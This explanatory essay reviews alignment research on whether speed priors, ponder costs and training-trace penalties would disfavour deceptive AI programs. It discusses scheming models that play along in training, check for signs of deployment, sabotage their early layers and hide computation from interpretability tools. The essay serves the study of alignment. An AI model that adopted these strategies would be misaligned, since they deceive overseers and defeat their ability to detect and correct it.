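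Evan Hubinger's *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022) gives the basic reason to hope that a speed prior would favor honest programs over deceptive ones. Both have to work out how to do well at the task, but a deceptive program also has to work out that doing well serves its other aim, which takes extra time.

*The speed simplicity prior is probably anti deceptive* makes the comparison more concrete with three programs that all perform well in training.

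| Program | Description | Running time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest, with the training goal stored | Medium | Shortest |
| Deceptive, works out the training goal afresh each time | Shortest | Longest |
| Deceptive, with the goal stored and a check for whether training is over | Longest | Slightly above the honest program |

The honest program has a shorter description than the one with the check and takes fewer steps. The deceptive program that works everything out afresh is harder to rule out, because its description is shorter than the honest program's. Suppose storing the goal takes 100 bits and working it out takes 50 steps. If training weighs a step the same as a bit, the deceptive program's total penalty is 50 bits lower than the honest program's. If a step weighs as much as three bits, it is 50 bits higher. The post argues that using a stored fact usually takes less computation than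 rediscovering it, because a search has to go through several candidates.

This argument concerns deception that training favours from the start. A network might instead learn a wrong aim early in training and then behave well to protect that aim from further changes. The post sets that possibility aside, and a preference for speed among finished programs wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

### Building the preference into training

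Colognese's 2022 post asks how to implement a speed prior, and distinguishes two versions of it. A *max* speed prior looks at the most computation a program can use on any input. An *average-case* speed prior looks at the average over a set of inputs. Here is an example with four tasks and invented step counts:

| Program | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average | Maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
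| Honest | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Deceptive | 4 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 6.5 | 10 |

The deceptive program plans on the three easier tasks, where it has steps to spare, and behaves honestly on the hardest. A max speed prior penalises the two programs equally, but an average-case one penalises the honest program less. Colognese therefore favours the average-case version.

In Colognese's idealised scheme, training searches only among programs with a small average budget, and raises the budget slowly until one of them does the task well. One way to imitate this in practice is to train ever larger networks until one is good enough, but that would take far too much compute. Another way, which takes less, is *pondering*, where a network runs several times on the same task and feeds its output back into its input. Training starts with few runs and allows more only if performance is poor. Since every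 task gets the same number of runs, this is a max speed prior. To get an average-case prior, Colognese suggests either training a second model to predict how many runs each task needs or adding a ponder cost, which penalises the network for its average number of runs.

Slowly raising the budget trains the core at each budget, so the core has to fit its work into the available runs. A second model that only reads a finished network can only stop the core earlier, while a ponder cost may also change the core itself.

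The last proposal is *early exiting*, which attaches output layers to a network's hidden layers and changes the loss to reward early answers. A standard objection is that this may only find the network's fastest sub-network. Suppose a 24-layer network has an answer after layer 16. Exiting there saves eight layers, but the first 16 may be the same as training would have produced anyway, including any deceptive planning they contain. Colognese also warns that a deceptive network could sabotage its own early layers, for example by leaving out a key detail until the end. Early answers would then be bad, and training would let the network use more layers.

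### Two programs with the same answers

Whether stopping early removes deceptive planning depends on when in the run the planning happens. Suppose two programs give the same answers. The honest one takes 4 steps. The deceptive one takes the same 4 steps plus 2 that serve a hidden aim. At 0.01 per step, the total penalty is 0.04 for the honest program and 0.06 for the deceptive one.

| Where the hidden work happens | Steps | Charge | Result of stopping after step 4 |
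| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After the answer | 6 | 0.06 | Same answer, without the hidden work |
| Before the answer | 6 | 0.06 | Unfinished answer |
| In the same steps as the answer | 4 | 0.04 | Same answer, with the hidden work |

If the hidden work comes after the answer, the gate can learn to stop at step 4 and reduce the penalty by 0.02. The core's weights can stay the same, so the planning routine is still in the network. It would run again if someone raised the exit threshold after training to get better answers. Planning after an answer can't shape that answer, so it is dangerous mainly when the network keeps its state for later inputs, as networks with Adaptive Computation Time do between items in a sequence.

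If the hidden work comes first, stopping early doesn't help. Suppose the network's error loss is 0.50 at step 4 and 0.02 at step 6. Stopping at step 4 would reduce the ponder cost by 0.02 but increase the error loss by 0.48, so the gate learns to continue. The total loss is then 0.08, compared with 0.06 for the honest program. Only changing the core's weights so that the useful work starts at step 1 can close that gap.

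Training may not find a better program even if one exists. Gradient descent makes small changes that immediately lower the loss. If the useful steps rely on the state that the hidden steps leave behind, weakening the hidden steps may increase the error before it reduces the ponder cost. *Open question* describes an extreme case, in which the hidden subprogram is so well obfuscated that no efficient procedure can turn the circuit into a smaller one that still solves the problem.

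If the hidden work shares its steps with the useful work, both programs have a ponder cost of 0.04. Increasing the penalty per step raises both ponder costs equally, so it doesn't favor either program.

A ponder cost can act as a speed prior only if it influences the core, its count includes the hidden work, and it still has some effect when inputs come from outside training, where a deceptive program would do most of its harm.

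### Influence on the core

Training pressure on the number of steps can affect the core. Popescu and colleagues showed this in arithmetic networks, and Mishra and colleagues showed it in language models.

But influencing the core doesn't necessarily mean favouring fast programs. In Popescu and colleagues' work, the cores trained jointly with gates were slower, less accurate or both, and Ouro's uniform prior doesn't favour speed even in theory.

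None of these networks contained a deceptive program for the penalty to remove, so the results show only that the core can change. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) still lists, in its Alignment Project, the question of which optimiser or architecture choices most bias training towards helpful or deceptive behaviour.

### What the count leaves out

*Musings on the Speed Prior* treats the speed prior as a family of measures. For a circuit, the measure can be the total number of logic gates (size) or the longest chain of gates from input to output (depth). For a step-by-step program, it can be the maximum or average running time.

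Suppose the honest program in the example is a circuit with 4 layers of 100 gates each, and the deceptive one uses 50 extra gates per layer for its hidden planning. Both have a depth of 4, but their sizes are 400 and 600. A size penalty is therefore lower for the honest circuit, while a depth penalty is the same for both. A ponder cost is a coarse depth penalty, because it counts passes through a whole block of layers.

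This gap matters in practice because the networks in Zhang and colleagues' experiments did more work in each loop when the budget was tightened.

A more basic objection is that ordinary training doesn't choose between fast and slow programs. It adjusts the weights of a network with a fixed structure, which performs the same number of operations whatever the weights are. On this view, theories about programs of different lengths and speeds are a poor guide to deep learning. A halting gate partly answers the objection, because the number of steps then depends on what the network has learned. But the objection still holds within a step, since an idle step takes as many operations as one used for planning.

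A better count would have to measure how much of that arithmetic is useful. Colognese suggests that better interpretability tools might let researchers measure a network's computation directly and penalise it. This would be closer to penalising circuit size, but a crude version could lead the network to encode the same computation in a form the tool can't detect.

### Inputs outside training

A deceptive program doesn't have to plan during training. *The speed simplicity prior is probably anti deceptive* describes one that checks for a sign that training is over, such as the factors of a number too large for the developers to factor. Until that sign appears, the program only does the task.

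Suppose this check runs alongside the useful work, and the two planning steps run only if it succeeds. It never succeeds in training, so the program's penalty is 0.04, the same as the honest program's. Even if one training input in a hundred triggered the planning, the average penalty would rise by only 0.0002. If the check needed its own step, it would add 0.01 to the penalty on every input. That would put the program at a disadvantage to the honest one, but because of the check rather than the planning.

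The ponder cost penalises steps only during training. After that, the gate still decides when to stop, but its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs depends on what it happened to learn. A network that averaged few steps in training can also take more later, as Ibrahimli and colleagues' addition network did on long sums. A hard cap on steps still applies in deployment, but it has the same weakness as a max speed prior, because on easy inputs the network can use the spare steps for hidden work.

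Some alignment researchers have looked for a penalty aimed at this problem. *Training Trace Priors* (2022) treats deception as behaviour that nothing in training ever triggers, and treats as suspect any part of a model that training never exercises. *Training trace priors and speed priors* (2022) discusses the simplest version, which penalises every circuit gate whose output stays constant throughout training. A gate that checks whether training is over would be penalised, because its output is always "no" until deployment.

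Unlike a ponder cost, this penalty applies even if the hidden routine never runs. But a slightly more complex circuit could avoid it by doing the check in different places for different inputs, so that no single gate always has the same output.

### How much would deception cost?

Deception might take so little extra computation that even a penalty counting all of it would be small. Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* examines the extra computation needed by models that play along in training to gain power later. Such a model has to decide that playing along is worthwhile and keep checking whether the time to act has come. If it sabotages its developers' work in the meantime, it also has to avoid getting caught.

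Carlsmith thinks the decision itself may be easy, and expects the checking to be harder when developers monitor the model and set traps for it. Sabotage would be the most demanding, but a model doesn't have to engage in it.

Carlsmith roughly estimates how much computation a deceptive model uses just to decide to play along. A model with 1,000 layers might perform just under 10,000 steps in sequence on each input. If the decision takes ten of them, it uses about 0.1% of the computation that could have gone to the task. A deceptive model may also have a simpler goal, which takes fewer parameters to store. Carlsmith puts that saving at no more than about 0.0001% of the parameters, and so guesses that the extra reasoning matters more than the simpler goal.

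That comparison favours honest models, but the amounts are tiny. Carlsmith notes that both could easily be lost in the noise of training, and that choices such as when to stop training may have larger effects. A ponder cost is also unlikely to reflect them. Ten thousand steps in 1,000 layers is ten steps per layer, so the decision could fit into one layer. For a model that loops a block of 22 layers, the ponder cost would increase only if the decision pushed other work into an additional loop.

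Another objection is that a model may not have to repeat this extra computation. It could work out once that playing along is a good strategy and reuse that conclusion from then on. Averaged over a long training run, the extra computation would be close to zero. Hubinger makes a similar point in *Musings on the Speed Prior*, where a model that can store its conclusion only needs the computation to look it up.

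One reply is that a network with no memory between inputs can't save its conclusion for later. Gradient descent would have to put the conclusion into the weights, and it isn't obvious that this would happen. Carlsmith adds that a conclusion stored in the weights takes up space, which replaces a speed penalty with a simplicity penalty. Training might also keep the stored habit of doing well and discard the hidden aim that first led to it. And a model can't store in advance the result of a check that depends on its current situation.

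*The speed simplicity prior is probably anti deceptive* concedes that a speed prior may have no effect on a model with memory between inputs, because one long stretch of planning can serve every later input. The post recommends avoiding such memory.

Critics of this scenario argue that a single pass through a transformer is too shallow for deceptive planning, because it can't even multiply arbitrarily long numbers. The usual answer is that long multiplication needs many sequential steps, while the reasoning behind a simple deception may need only about six. If so, that reasoning fits easily inside one pass, and a penalty on the number of passes would not affect it.

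Tighter budgets may still make deception harder when combined with good monitoring. Carlsmith compares an innocent person, who can answer questions about the night of a murder from memory, with the murderer, who has to invent a story and keep it consistent. The murderer's disadvantage grows when there is little time to think. Colognese also expects checks for deception to strengthen a speed prior, because evading them takes more computation. The penalty would work here because honest answers are easier to give in time, so it would need to leave honest programs enough steps to do the task.

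### Fast searches that find simple programs

Hubinger raised a deeper problem in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), an attempt to answer Christiano's question. The fastest way to solve some tasks may be to search for a suitable program and then run it, but the fastest search needn't find the fastest program. Classifying an image using a set of labelled examples may be one such task, since people solve it by training a model.

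Suppose a search that tries simple programs first takes 50 steps to find a good one, which then takes 20 steps to run. A longer search of 500 steps would find a program that runs in 5. The totals are 70 and 505, so a penalty on all the steps favours the quick search and the slower program it finds. A preference for speed in the outer program can therefore favour simple inner programs, and so favour deception if simple programs are more likely to be deceptive, as Hubinger argues elsewhere in the post.

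The formal argument combines many such tasks into one large task. The smallest circuit for the large task has to contain the search, and if the search finds a deceptive program on any of the tasks, the smallest circuit is deceptive too. This conclusion assumes that searching is the fastest approach to these tasks and that the search sometimes finds something deceptive.

A commenter doubted the assumption about searching, arguing that if speed is all that matters, the fastest program should contain ready-made answers, or at least a ready-made method for each kind of task, and do no search at all. Hubinger replied that a table of answers grows with the number of tasks, while a learning algorithm stays the same size. For example, it is hard to do much better than something like gradient descent when finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function.

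*Musings on the Speed Prior* defends speed priors differently, arguing that simplicity priors may have the same weakness. The simplest search doesn't necessarily look for the program that is simplest by the same standard. A speed prior would then be no worse than the alternatives, but it still wouldn't guarantee honesty.

For a halting network, the search would have to happen inside the core. The ponder cost would penalise the total number of steps taken by the search and by the program it finds. It does not specify that the inner search should prefer fast programs. Someone would have to design that preference separately, and *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* leaves open what kind of objective could produce it.

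### Shortcuts and the price of speed

A strong preference for speed can also produce programs that work only on familiar inputs. Hubinger's example is a simulation of spheres bouncing in a box. With 100 spheres, there are 4,950 pairs that might collide. If the spheres stay close to their neighbours during training, a program can save time by checking only nearby pairs, perhaps 300. It will be just as accurate on the training data but fail once the spheres start to mix.

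Other shortcuts include memorising answers in a table and unrolling loops. For example, a program trained to add columns of up to eight numbers might contain eight separate additions instead of a loop, so it would ignore a ninth number. A looped network is less prone to unrolling across steps because it uses the same weights at each step, but it can still unroll a loop within a step.

More varied training data would help, since a simulation that had to handle mixing spheres couldn't leave out the distant pairs. Colognese suggests testing during training how well the network handles other kinds of input. Both remedies make the fast shortcut lose accuracy where the developers can see it, but they don't help with inputs the developers didn't think of, including those that would trigger a deceptive program's misbehavior.

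Choosing the strength of the penalty is also difficult. Hubinger points out that most speed priors need a setting for how much weight speed gets relative to simplicity, and arguing that some setting would favour honest programs is not enough to find it. A ponder cost has the same problem, because its penalty per step must be high enough to rule out the deceptive program but low enough to leave the honest program the steps it needs.

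Hubinger also cites *double descent*, in which a model barely large enough to fit its training data performs worse on new data than both smaller and larger models. If a smaller model counts as a faster one, a speed prior would select one of the worst sizes. A ponder cost doesn't run into this problem directly, because it reduces the number of passes and leaves the number of weights unchanged. Hubinger similarly replies that models with very different ratios of width to depth can perform equally well, so penalising depth should not reduce performance much. Such a penalty still would not count work done in parallel.
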